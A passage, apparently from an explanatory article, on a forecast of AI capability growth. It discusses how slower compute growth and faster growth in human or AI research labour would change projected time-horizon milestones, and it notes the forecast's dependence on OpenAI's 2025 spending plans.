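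The most important omission is labour, especially AI labour. In an appendix, the researchers add human staff, which has grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI raised growth in research labour to fourfold a year just as compute growth slowed, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about 15%. This variant assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. If they can't, extra AI researchers would help much less.

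None of the predicted delays has had time to appear, because the projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028. The forecast also depends on OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, so if the company spends far more than planned, the milestones could arrive early even if the equations are right.
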